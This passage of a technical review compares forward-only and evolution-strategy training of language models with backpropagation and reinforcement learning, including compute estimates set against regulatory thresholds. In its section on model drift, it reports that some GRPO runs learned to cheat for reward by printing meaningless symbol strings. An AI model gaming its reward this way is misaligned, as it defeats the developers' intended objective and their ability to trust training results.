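The factor of d in the previous section rests on the pessimistic assumption that the loss has its sharpest curvature, K, in all d directions. A random step moves about equally far in every direction, so the harm from its sideways movement depends on the sum of the curvatures. If most directions are nearly flat, this sum is much smaller than K times d.

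Malladi and colleagues therefore replace d with the effective rank, which is

r = (sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature).

If the loss curves equally in all directions, r equals d. Suppose instead that a model has a million weights and that the loss has a curvature of 1 in ten directions and 0.00001 in all the others. The curvatures then add up to about 20, and r is also about 20. With one random direction per update, the theorem replaces d with roughly r + 2, so training slows down by a factor of about 22 rather than a million. Strictly, the curvatures in the theorem are upper bounds that must hold everywhere a single update could reach.

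The argument depends on the model being pretrained. The proof assumes that the model has already trained for many steps on the new objective, and that this has left the loss with only a few sharply curved directions. Pretraining does not exactly meet this assumption, but a prompt can make the new task resemble pretraining. For film reviews, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank after the review, and the model fills the blank with "great" or "terrible". In a short test on RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class, MeZO reached 89.6 per cent with this prompt and 51.9 per cent without it, barely better than guessing. The argument gives no reason to expect similar success when training starts from random weights.

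Malladi and colleagues did not measure r, because that takes too much computation for a large model. They cite earlier work that found nearly all curvatures close to zero in other trained networks, and work that fine-tuned language models by adjusting fewer than 200 parameters. Their own evidence is indirect but quite good. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix-tuning all learned at similar rates over the first 5,000 updates, although LoRA and prefix-tuning train less than 1 per cent as many weights. If the number of trained weights determined the speed, those two should have learned far faster. They also used 20,000 updates for every OPT model from 13 to 66 billion weights, whereas a slowdown proportional to d would have required five times as many updates for the largest as for the smallest.

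Later researchers have relied on this explanation more than they have tested it. In *AdaMeZO*, Cai, Chen and Zhu (2026) assume the low effective rank in their convergence analysis. Tan and colleagues mention it, but their convergence bound still contains the full number of weights.

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) come closer to a test in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*. They estimated the curvature along 8,000 random directions during fine-tuning and found that the values within a single update ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. If billions of directions contributed equally to the curvature, most random directions would give nearly the same value, so this wide range fits the idea that a few sharp directions dominate. But they did not measure r, and rounding errors could also produce large swings, because the estimate divides small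 differences between losses by the square of a tiny step.

### Forty-three times the compute, half the GPU-hours

A MeZO update takes less compute than an Adam update on the same data, but MeZO needs many more of them. The appendix by Malladi and colleagues gives the settings for the OPT runs, from which the total follows:

| | MeZO | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 20,000 | 625 |
| Examples per update | 16 | 8 |
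| Forward-pass equivalents per example | 2 | 3 |
| Total forward-pass equivalents, each over one example | 640,000 | 15,000 |

MeZO used about 43 times as much compute as Adam. It went through its 1,000 training examples 320 times, while Adam went through them five times. Adam had mostly converged, but MeZO could still improve with more updates. On RoBERTa-large, MeZO made 100,000 updates and Adam made 1,000, so MeZO used 67 times as much compute if both used the same batch size.

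Malladi and colleagues also report that MeZO took half as many GPU-hours as Adam on OPT-30B. A MeZO update took 5.9 seconds on one GPU, and an Adam update took 45.6 seconds on eight. Over all the updates, that comes to 33 GPU-hours for MeZO and 63 for Adam.

This happened because Adam's GPUs did very little arithmetic per second. The examples in this timing test averaged 400 tokens, so MeZO's GPU performed roughly 130 trillion operations per second and each of Adam's performed about 1.6 trillion. MeZO did 43 times as much arithmetic as Adam, but its GPU worked about 80 times as fast as each of Adam's. Adam needed eight GPUs to hold the model and its training data structures, and each GPU processed one example at a time. The GPUs probably spent most of their time exchanging weights and gradients.

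The same calculation for smaller models gives a very different result:

| Model | MeZO, GPU-hours | Adam, GPU-hours | MeZO relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.5 | 0.14 | 33 times |
| OPT-2.7B | 7.8 | 0.23 | 34 times |
| OPT-13B | 15.0 | 9.5 | 1.6 times |
| OPT-30B | 32.8 | 63.3 | 0.52 times |

When Adam fits on one GPU, MeZO takes over 30 times as long, which is fairly close to the ratio of the arithmetic the two methods do. MeZO's disadvantage shrinks only when Adam has to be split across several GPUs. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that any saving in time depends on the implementation and isn't inherent to MeZO. With a training system that kept its GPUs busy, Adam would probably be faster at 30 billion weights.

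Both runs are small in absolute terms. With 400-token examples, fine-tuning OPT-13B with MeZO takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and 15 hours on a single GPU. A treaty that used a backward-pass test to regulate fine-tuning at this scale would miss the MeZO run, and a 43-fold increase in compute would hardly deter anyone.

### What the successors improved

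Several later methods keep MeZO's low memory use and try to make more progress with each forward pass. *FZOO* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses eight random directions per update. It measures the loss once along each direction and once at the original weights, which takes nine forward passes, and divides the update by the standard deviation of the eight losses. This makes the step longer where the loss is nearly flat, because the eight losses are similar there, and shorter where it is steep.

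Dang and colleagues report that FZOO needs 18 times fewer forward passes than MeZO on RoBERTa-large, where its speed is close to Adam's, but only three times fewer on average across all models. They count a backward pass as three forward passes, so an Adam update counts as four in their comparison instead of the usual three. Under the usual count, FZOO's compute relative to Adam's is a third higher than they show. A threefold reduction in forward passes would lower the ratio of 43 for the OPT runs to about 14.

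AdaMeZO, by Cai and colleagues, imitates Adam's running averages. Storing these averages alongside the weights would take three times the memory of the weights alone, so AdaMeZO rebuilds approximate versions from the seeds and slopes of the last ten updates, one block of the model at a time. On film reviews, it reached MeZO's final loss with about 70 per cent fewer forward passes on each of three models. Each update took about 50 per cent longer than MeZO's, so AdaMeZO cut the total time by a little over half.

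Their timings also show how much running time a count of forward-pass equivalents leaves out. On OPT-1.3B with one example at a time, a MeZO update took 0.21 seconds and an Adam update took 0.12, although MeZO's forward passes involve less arithmetic. MeZO also has to generate billions of random numbers and change the weights repeatedly, which takes time. Adam used only 4.4 times as much memory as MeZO in this test, compared with 12 times as much on OPT-13B.

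GRZO, the method of Tan and colleagues, gives every example in a batch its own random direction. It makes these directions from one shared noise matrix per layer by flipping the signs of different rows and columns for each example. A batch of 16 examples therefore tests 16 directions in the same two forward passes. GRZO then scales the results by how much they vary within the batch, an idea from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The benefit depends on how similar the examples' gradients are, ranging from that of 16 directions when they all point the same way to none when they are perpendicular to each other.

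Tan and colleagues say that the extra directions need no additional forward passes, and peak memory stays within 0.5 per cent of inference. But each layer does a second matrix multiplication as large as its usual one, so a GRZO update takes roughly as much computation as four forward passes instead of two. Measured time per update rose by 23 per cent. In their tests on larger models, every method had 20,000 updates with 16 examples each, so GRZO can be compared fairly directly with backpropagation. On Llama3-8B, GRZO used about a third more arithmetic than Adam but averaged 78.6 over nine tasks, against 84.7 for Adam.

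One of their tables compares zeroth-order methods given 512 examples per class with backpropagation given only 16, using backpropagation scores from Malladi and colleagues. This makes the zeroth-order methods seem well ahead on RoBERTa-large. With 512 examples per class, backpropagation averages 83.8 and GRZO 81.1.

Chaubard and colleagues make far fewer updates and use more computation for each one. Their best run on OPT-13B has only 70 updates, but each uses 128 examples and 160 directions. An extra forward pass at the original weights gives a rough estimate of the curvature along each direction, and the method gives less weight to directions with sharp curvature. Malladi and colleagues had seen little benefit from extra directions, but they tested at most 16, with a limit of only 10,000 forward passes.

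This run reached 94.5 per cent on film reviews, against 91.4 for MeZO and 92.0 for the backpropagation baseline. Chaubard and colleagues conclude that their method needs less compute than MeZO, but they count 100,000 updates for MeZO, which is the number for RoBERTa-large. The score of 91.4 comes from an OPT-13B run with 20,000 updates, or 40,000 forward passes over 16 examples each. Their own run took 179,000 such passes, so it used about 4.5 times as much compute as MeZO and about 190 times as much as Adam in the original tests. Their method's advantage is that the forward passes within an update can run in parallel, so a large cluster could finish the 70 updates quickly.

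| Method and test | Score | MeZO | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FZOO, RoBERTa-large, 6 tasks, 16 examples per class | 71.4 | 67.4 | 73.1 |
| AdaMeZO, OPT-1.3B, 11 tasks | 63.1 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| AdaMeZO, Llama with 3 billion weights, 11 tasks | 64.1 | 61.4 | 70.3 |
| GRZO, Llama3-8B, 9 tasks | 78.6 | 75.6 | 84.7 |
| GRZO, OPT-13B, 9 tasks | 70.5 | 67.9 | 78.4 |
| Probe-space preconditioning, OPT-13B, film reviews only | 94.5 | 91.4 | 92.0 |

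Averaged over several tasks, the successors score 2 to 4 points higher than MeZO and 2 to 8 points lower than backpropagation. A successor beats backpropagation on only one task, an easy one for which Tan and colleagues report 95.3 for Adam. The ranking of the successors is less certain. On the nine tasks in the Llama3-8B comparison, FZOO averages 77.6 in Dang and colleagues' results and 76.5 in Tan and colleagues', so half of GRZO's lead over FZOO depends on which results one uses.

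### Are the tasks too easy?

Most of this evidence comes from the same few benchmarks. Nine of the eleven OPT tasks require the model to choose from a short list of answers, and the prompts turn that choice into ordinary text prediction. A sceptic can reasonably say that the pretrained model already has the necessary abilities and only has to learn which one to use. On this view, fine-tuning by forward passes can bring out abilities the model gained through backpropagation, but may not be able to add many new ones.

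Some of the results support the sceptic. Malladi and colleagues also tested OPT-13B with 32 solved examples in its prompt and no training. The examples raised its score on DROP from 14.6 to 29.6, only slightly below MeZO's 31.4. WiC is a better test of learning because solved examples did not help there. OPT-13B scored 50.5 with them, about what guessing would give, while MeZO reached 61.1 and Adam 70.1. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap on WiC with Llama3-8B, where GRZO scored 59.8 and Adam 72.6.

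MeZO did well on SQuAD, however, where the model has to write its answer instead of choosing one. MeZO scored 84.7, almost level with Adam and well above the 75.9 that OPT-13B achieved with solved examples in its prompt. But the answers are short and the passage contains the information, so this is much easier than teaching a model to write programs or solve hard maths problems.

In their position paper, Liu and colleagues argue that results so far have been modest because methods usually perturb every weight separately. If they are right, the methods are immature, and a better choice of directions should help with harder tasks. The fine-tuning evidence for this is mixed. LoRA and prefix-tuning did not make MeZO learn noticeably faster. When Tan and colleagues combined GRZO with sparse, low-rank or low-precision perturbations, the combinations beat plain GRZO in 8 of 15 comparisons. The low-rank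 version scored 3.0 points higher than plain GRZO on BoolQ but 6.5 points lower on RTE.

The position paper's argument is a good reason to keep working on these methods, but it does not show that they can already handle harder tasks. They may still matter for a treaty, because if a pretrained model already has a dangerous ability, the light fine-tuning that MeZO can do may be enough to bring it out.

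## Can evolution strategies replace reinforcement learning in post-training?

Forward-only methods are much more competitive in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning, where MeZO needed about 43 times as much compute as backpropagation. Evolution strategies (ES) take about a quarter as much arithmetic per generated token as the usual reinforcement learning methods, and their accuracy on short maths problems is mostly within a few points. A developer who had to avoid backward passes would therefore lose least in this kind of training. But early reports that ES beats reinforcement learning seem to have relied on weak baselines, and ES may damage a model's other skills.

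### Why rewards suit forward-only methods

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains on existing answers, and each token is a separate target. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and gets one reward for the whole of it, often 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward like this carries at most one bit of information, even if the answer runs to thousands of tokens.

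Backpropagation can't differentiate a program that marks answers right or wrong, so reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The two main methods for language models are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) describes GRPO as sampling several answers to the same question and comparing their rewards. GRPO therefore doesn't need a second network to predict rewards, which PPO usually has.

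Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a right answer scores 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The backward pass then computes how to make every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these scores. A clipping rule limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.

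GRPO gives every token in a right answer the same credit, including false starts the model later corrected. The backward pass calculates exactly how each weight affects the probability of each token, but not which tokens earned the reward. GRPO's gradient estimate is therefore noisy too, and the noise tends to grow with the length of the answer. The randomness comes from sampling tokens in GRPO and from altering weights in ES.

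Theory still seems to favour reinforcement learning for large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues, in which the difficulty of searching over weights, as ES does, grows with the square of the number of weights. The difficulty of searching over actions (tokens, for a language model), as reinforcement learning does, grows with the fourth power of the task's length. On this account, ES would seem hopeless for a model with billions of weights, unless only a few directions in weight space matter much, as the effective-rank explanation of MeZO's success assumes.

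ES has a clear advantage in arithmetic per token. For a model with N parameters, the counts are:

| Step | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the answer | 2N | 2N |
| Run the answer forwards again for training | none | 2N |
| Run the backward pass | none | 4N |
| Total per generated token | 2N | 8N |

A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 billion operations per token with ES and 56 billion with GRPO. Many developers also run a frozen copy of the original model over each answer, to penalise the new model for drifting away from it. This adds 2N operations per token, for a GRPO total of 10N. In ordinary fine-tuning, where the model doesn't have to generate the answers, MeZO reduced computation per example by much less, using the equivalent of two forward passes where backpropagation uses three.

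Dropping the training step usually saves a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic. Generation produces each answer one token at a time and often leaves the GPU waiting for memory, while training processes all of an answer's tokens together. If a GPU reached 10 per cent of its peak speed in generation and 40 per cent in training, generation would take 57 per cent of GRPO's running time. Dropping the training step would then save 43 per cent of the time, although it saves 75 per cent of the arithmetic.

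### From video games to billions of weights

The idea of replacing reinforcement learning with ES is older than today's language models. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues trained neural networks with ES on control tasks and video games. According to Qiu and colleagues, ES performed about as well as reinforcement learning on these tasks but needed more samples. It also ran well on many machines at once because they only had to exchange scores.

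These networks were tiny by current standards. ES experiments up to 2025 rarely used models with more than a few million weights, and researchers generally assumed that larger models would need enormous populations. Qiu and colleagues put the population size used by Salimans and colleagues at 10,000, but Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440.

Qiu and colleagues altered all the weights in models with up to 8 billion weights, using a population of just 30 altered copies. They scored each copy by its average reward on the training questions, then converted the 30 averages into standard scores before making the usual ES update. Their program saves memory much as MeZO does.

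Each copy always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer to the same question every time. Any difference in reward between two copies must therefore come from their weights rather than from random sampling. Qiu and colleagues left out several common improvements, including mirrored copies and the Adam optimizer.

Sarkar and colleagues point out that this approach collects hundreds of answers from each altered copy to keep the GPUs busy, so one update with a population of 30 uses thousands of answers. Those answers make each copy's score more reliable, but the update still has only 30 directions to combine.

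The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 102 from 2, 3, 7 and 25 with 25 × (7 − 3) + 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its third column shows the best result among PPO and two versions of GRPO.

| Model | Untrained | Best reinforcement learning result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
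| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES outscored reinforcement learning on all seven models with a single set of training settings, while Qiu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the drift penalty separately for each reinforcement learning run. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, ES scored 66.8, and PPO and the two GRPO versions scored between 52.8 and 55.1.

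All methods evaluated the same number of training samples, but Qiu and colleagues report that ES usually matched reinforcement learning's final accuracy with less than 20 per cent of those evaluations. With answers of equal length and a quarter of the arithmetic per token, ES would need about a twentieth of GRPO's compute to do so.

The smallest Qwen model illustrates one possible advantage of ES. Before training, it got only one question in a thousand right, so nearly every group of GRPO answers would be entirely wrong. When all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO has no basis for reinforcing one answer over another. Qiu and colleagues suggest that random changes to the weights can produce a better model even when the original gives almost no answers that earn a reward.

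### A stronger baseline removes the lead

The independent replication is less favourable. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the ES program from Qiu and colleagues against GRPO from a widely used library, VERL. They trained two small models on 200 examples per task, with the same batch size and number of answers for both methods. Two of their eight comparisons repeat Countdown tests from the original work:

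| Countdown accuracy, per cent | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| ES, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 16.8 |
| ES, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 15.2 |
| GRPO, Qiu and colleagues, better version | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 37.6 |

On the Qwen model, both methods scored higher in the replication, so part of the difference may come from how the models were tested. For example, Abdi and colleagues report each run's best accuracy, and they mention evaluation protocols as a possible cause. The Llama result is harder to explain this way, because ES scored almost the same in both laboratories while GRPO's score rose from 14.5 to 37.6. The original GRPO runs were probably poor, despite the tuning.

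GRPO beat ES in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two models and four tasks: Countdown, GSM8K (school maths problems), and two harder sets, MATH and OlympiadBench. With Qwen, GRPO led by 3 to 4 points on every task. With Llama, ES led by 1.4 points on GSM8K and was nearly level on OlympiadBench. Abdi and colleagues summarise the gap as 3 to 4 points for both models, but that leaves out GRPO's 22-point lead on Countdown with Llama.

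Even so, ES did well. It reached its best accuracy in about as many updates as GRPO on every task except Countdown, and an ES update takes about a quarter of the arithmetic of a GRPO update on the same answers. ES also used the settings Qiu and colleagues had found for Countdown, without new tuning for the other tasks.

Tuning can matter a great deal for ES, however. When Kaya and Hashemi quadrupled the noise on the weights in EGGROLL, the low-rank version of ES, average reward fell by 70 to 100 per cent on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Still, the original Countdown tests used uniform settings, which shows that one good choice can work for several models.

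### What the model forgets

Abdi and colleagues tested whether the Qwen model kept its earlier abilities as it learned Countdown. Throughout training, they measured its accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday description.

With ES, the Countdown score was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling after that and ended about 10 per cent below its best level. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable throughout. Stopping the ES run at 200 updates would have prevented part of the drop, but a developer would have to test many other skills to know when to stop.

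After 500 updates, ES had also moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. GRPO left close to 95 per cent of the weights almost unchanged, with changes below one millionth, while ES altered most of the weights.

This is roughly what the variance formula for ES predicts. With 1.5 billion weights and 30 directions, the relative squared error of an update is about 50 million, so the update is about 7,000 times as long as its component along the gradient. The components perpendicular to the gradient point in unrelated directions from one update to the next, so they partly cancel. Even so, if the gradient stayed the same for 500 updates, the total movement would be about 300 times as long as its component along the gradient. Movement that doesn't hurt performance on Countdown could still damage the model's other abilities.

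Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They used ES to train models to judge whether they know the answer to a factual question, then examined which weight changes produced the improvement. Most of it came from the small share of weights that changed the most. If this holds more widely, a developer might be able to undo the other changes and keep the new skill, although these experiments didn't test whether that prevents forgetting.

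Qiu and colleagues had concluded that ES preserves the original model better than GRPO. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give shorter answers and measured how far its output probabilities moved from the original ones (the KL divergence). In two settings with similar rewards, 0.919 for ES and 0.911 for GRPO, the divergence was 0.81 for ES and 1.59 for GRPO, all averaged over four runs. Some GRPO runs with a weak penalty for moving away from the original model learned to cheat by printing short strings of meaningless symbols. The ES runs did not, although they had no such penalty.

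These findings are compatible, because Qiu and colleagues measured divergence on prompts from the task the model had trained on. A model can behave much as before on those prompts and still lose an unrelated skill. The HellaSwag result measures forgetting more directly but covers only one small model, one training task and one old skill. Abdi and colleagues note that a larger population would reduce the randomness of the updates. A developer could also include questions about old skills in the reward, since ES can train on any score.

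### Larger populations with EGGROLL

EGGROLL makes large populations practical by giving each copy noise that takes little memory and extra arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues tested it on RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. For each answer it is generating, RWKV-7 keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, whereas a transformer stores values for every one of them. RWKV-7 therefore leaves more memory for running many copies at once.

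EGGROLL reached 35 per cent accuracy on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight model, while GRPO reached 23 per cent on the same single GPU in the same time. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers in parallel, each from a differently altered copy of the model, while GRPO could fit only 64 in memory. EGGROLL made 618 updates and GRPO made 915, so EGGROLL's advantage came from improving more with each update. EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, where it generated 8,192 answers in parallel against GRPO's 256.

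Using RWKV-7 probably helped EGGROLL. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO on Qwen transformers. Most leading open models are transformers, so the Qwen result is a better guide to what developers could expect.

Sarkar and colleagues trained the largest model in these experiments, which had 14 billion weights, on difficult maths problems for 12 hours using 32 GPUs. They allowed up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. They then tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, and on HMMT, a university-run maths tournament.

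| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13 per cent | 30 per cent |
| AIME 2025 | 7 per cent | 33 per cent |
| HMMT 2025 | 11 per cent | 13 per cent |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 2025 result corresponds to solving about ten problems instead of two. This is a large improvement, and AIME is far harder than Countdown. Part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish within 5,000 tokens, which would raise its score without adding new abilities. The small gain on HMMT is consistent with this, but it could also be small because HMMT was too hard for the model.

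Sarkar and colleagues did not run GRPO for comparison. They call it infeasible at this size because of the memory that the Adam optimizer needs. That may be true of their set-up, but other groups have published transformers with 14 and 32 billion weights trained by reinforcement learning, so size alone does not rule it out. The result shows that ES can improve a 14-billion-weight model on hard problems, but not whether GRPO would have done so faster.

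The compute for this run can only be an estimate. It assumes H100 GPUs, for which Sarkar and colleagues give a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, running at 30 per cent of that speed:

32 GPUs × 12 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The total would be 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 10 per cent utilization and 1.4 × 10²¹ at full utilization. The central estimate is about 60 times the compute of the MeZO run on OPT-13B and about 1/24,000 of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. At 2N operations per token, that much compute could generate about 15 billion tokens, or 3 million answers of the maximum length. GRPO would need about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate and train on the same number of tokens.

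### More updates in the same time

Kaya and Hashemi improved on EGGROLL with LOO-ROLL (for "leave one out"), the method described earlier that tries each direction once instead of twice and subtracts the average score of the other copies. They compared the two methods in fourteen settings, using transformers with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and running each method five times per setting.

| Model and test | EGGROLL | LOO-ROLL, same running time |
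|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 38.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 71.2 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 44.7 | 52.8 |

With equal running time, LOO-ROLL was significantly better in eleven of the fourteen settings (nine after correcting for multiple comparisons) and significantly worse in none. There was little difference on Countdown.

The gain came almost entirely from making more updates. In the 14-billion-weight MATH run, LOO-ROLL made 523 updates on average in about 29 hours, while EGGROLL made 200. When Kaya and Hashemi instead used the saved evaluations to test twice as many directions per update, the error of each update fell by half but accuracy barely changed. At this stage of training, then, a developer seems to gain more from many rough updates than from fewer, more accurate ones, which suggests that noise in the updates is not the main obstacle.

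The scores are rather low. LOO-ROLL scored 79.1 on GSM8K with a 14-billion-weight model, slightly below the 80.4 that Abdi and colleagues got from GRPO with a 1.5-billion-weight model. Limits on answer length or strict format rules could lower a capable model's score. So these results are useful for comparing the two versions of ES, but they are poor evidence of how ES compares with reinforcement learning.

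One H100 was enough for everything except the 14-billion-weight MATH runs, which used two. A small company could easily rent this hardware for the 29 hours.

### One good answer or many different ones

Accuracy on a single attempt may not be the right measure for every use. In mathematics or programming, a developer can let a model try a problem many times and keep any answer that passes a check. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If a model writes n answers to a question and c are right, the estimate is

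pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With two right answers out of ten, for example, pass@1 is 20 per cent and pass@2 is 38 per cent.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with reinforcement learning on this measure, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning was typically better with one attempt, and the two were level at about two. ES was better beyond that, and its lead kept growing up to the maximum of 128 attempts.

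Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on the kinds of answer that earned rewards, so the model stops producing some unusual but correct answers. Given enough attempts, the untrained Qwen2.5 models overtook their reinforcement-learning versions on GSM8K, but they never overtook the versions trained with ES. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to ES maximising the average reward of many altered copies, which favours weights that still work after small changes.

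A sceptic might suspect that ES keeps more variety only because it learns less. Hayes and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-weight maths model by counting the problems that each method gained and lost relative to the untrained model:

| Test | Gained, ES | Gained, reinforcement learning | Lost, ES | Lost, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
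| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

After ES, the model could solve more new problems than after reinforcement learning and had lost the ability to solve far fewer old ones, so too little learning can't be the whole explanation. ES also did better with majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts without checking any of them. On two of the three tests, majority voting gave worse results after reinforcement learning than before it.

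The low number of lost problems doesn't necessarily contradict the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found, because all these tests are in mathematics, the subject the models trained on. ES could well preserve a model's range within the subject it is learning and still damage its abilities elsewhere.

The baselines also call for some caution. For the comparisons on harder maths, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Hayes and colleagues used published models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, so they had no control over the training. Five of the seven researchers also worked on the original ES experiments or on the study of self-knowledge, so an independent test would be valuable. For single answers, the team now describes ES as comparable to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, whereas the original report claimed a clear win.

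### The largest runs and the step to longer tasks

Hayes and colleagues trained the largest model in these experiments, the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5. The run that used the most GPU time is probably Sarkar and colleagues' training of a 7-billion-weight RWKV-7 model on 128 GPUs, which they report also beat GRPO. They give its length as 12 hours in one place and 24 in another. Under the same assumptions as before, that comes to between 1.7 and 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, no more than 1/3,000 of the EU threshold.

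The teams behind these runs are mainly at universities and Cognizant AI Lab, a corporate research group, and they work with open models. Hayes and colleagues still describe reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as the standard way to post-train language models for reasoning.

Most of the tasks are maths problems that a program can mark instantly. The study of self-knowledge by Park and colleagues is a partial exception. Each altered copy of the model answers a factual question and is then asked separately whether it knows the answer, and the reward depends on both replies. After this training, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights became much better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it could not, and its accuracy on the questions rose from 36 to 51 per cent. ES can thus train on a score that combines separate conversations. But the replies were short, and the largest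 model had 7 billion weights.

Developers increasingly want models that can work for hours with tools, and results on short maths problems may not carry over to such work. Qiu and colleagues argue that ES should have an advantage in long tasks. The noise in a reinforcement learning update grows with the number of tokens that share one reward, while ES treats the whole attempt as a single trial, however long it is. But an ES update currently uses thousands of attempts, and if each one takes hours, most of the computation may go into running them, so avoiding the backward pass would matter much less. Hayes and colleagues suggest training ES directly on success in tasks with many steps, but leave this to future work.

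## Can a language model be pre-trained without backpropagation?

Researchers have pre-trained small language models with forward passes alone, but with poor results. In the closest comparison so far, a network with about 8 million weights reached a much lower loss after 50 GPU-hours of backpropagation than after 41,900 GPU-hours of forward-only training. The gap should widen as models grow, because the compute needed for an equally accurate forward-only update grows with the square of the number of weights.

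Pre-training lacks two things that help forward-only methods in post-training. First, a pretrained model's loss seems to curve sharply in only a few directions, so most of the noise in an update does little harm, but this may not be true of the random weights that pre-training starts from. Second, reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, while ordinary text gives a separate target at every position. In a 1,024-byte passage, backpropagation traces each of the 1,024 errors to the weights that contributed to it, but a forward-only method has only their average to work with.

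Papers on small models usually give the loss per byte, which is roughly one character of English. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible bytes and has a loss of 8 bits per byte. Each one-bit drop in loss means the model typically gives the right byte twice the probability. On ordinary English, a model that uses only the frequency of each character has a loss of 4 to 5 bits, and one that also uses which characters tend to follow others has a loss of roughly 3.5 bits. Some papers use nats instead, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

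### A million copies of an integer model

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pre-train EGG, a recurrent model with six layers, a width of 256 and about 4.9 million weights. They didn't have to design it to suit backpropagation. All its weights are 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, the format in which an H100 multiplies matrices fastest. EGG has no activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between the layers of an ordinary network. Instead, it is non-linear because results above 127 are clipped to 127.

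The updates use integers too. For each pair of mirrored copies, EGGROLL records only which copy did better on the same text. It adds up these results for each weight and moves the weight up or down by one if the total passes a threshold.

Sarkar and colleagues trained on MiniPile, a small collection of varied documents, with 16 sequences per update, and tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2, which is comparable to MeZO, did much worse than the large ones. The largest reached 3.40 bits per byte on a single GPU. Even that population tests only 524,288 directions for 4.9 million weights, so the variance formula gives a relative squared error of about 9. The true error is probably larger, because the formula assumes all the copies are run on the same text.

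For comparison, Sarkar and colleagues used backpropagation to train a Transformer with the same depth and width, also with 16 sequences per update. It reached 3.58 bits. EGG did better but used about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

This is weak evidence against backpropagation, because the Transformer was a poor baseline. Its loss of 3.58 bits is roughly what a table of character pairs would achieve on ordinary English, so it had learned very little. Sarkar and colleagues trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which usually makes slow progress on Transformers, while most developers use Adam or something similar. Batches of 16 sequences also make the gradient noisy. The two models have different architectures as well, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

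### Two experts instead of one network

Chaubard and colleagues compared forward-only methods more carefully in their study of model sharding. They used LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to save memory. Their models have about 8.44 million weights and read FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, one byte at a time. Their own method, SOMA, is the split into independent experts described earlier. At inference, it averages the predictions of up to four experts.

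Near 150 GPU-hours, the results were:

| Method | Updates | GPU-hours | Loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOMA, two experts, 64 directions per update | 65,000 | 150 | 2.54 |
| Single network, 64 directions | 30,000 | 152 | 2.89 |
| Single network, 256 directions | 1,320 | 150 | 3.04 |
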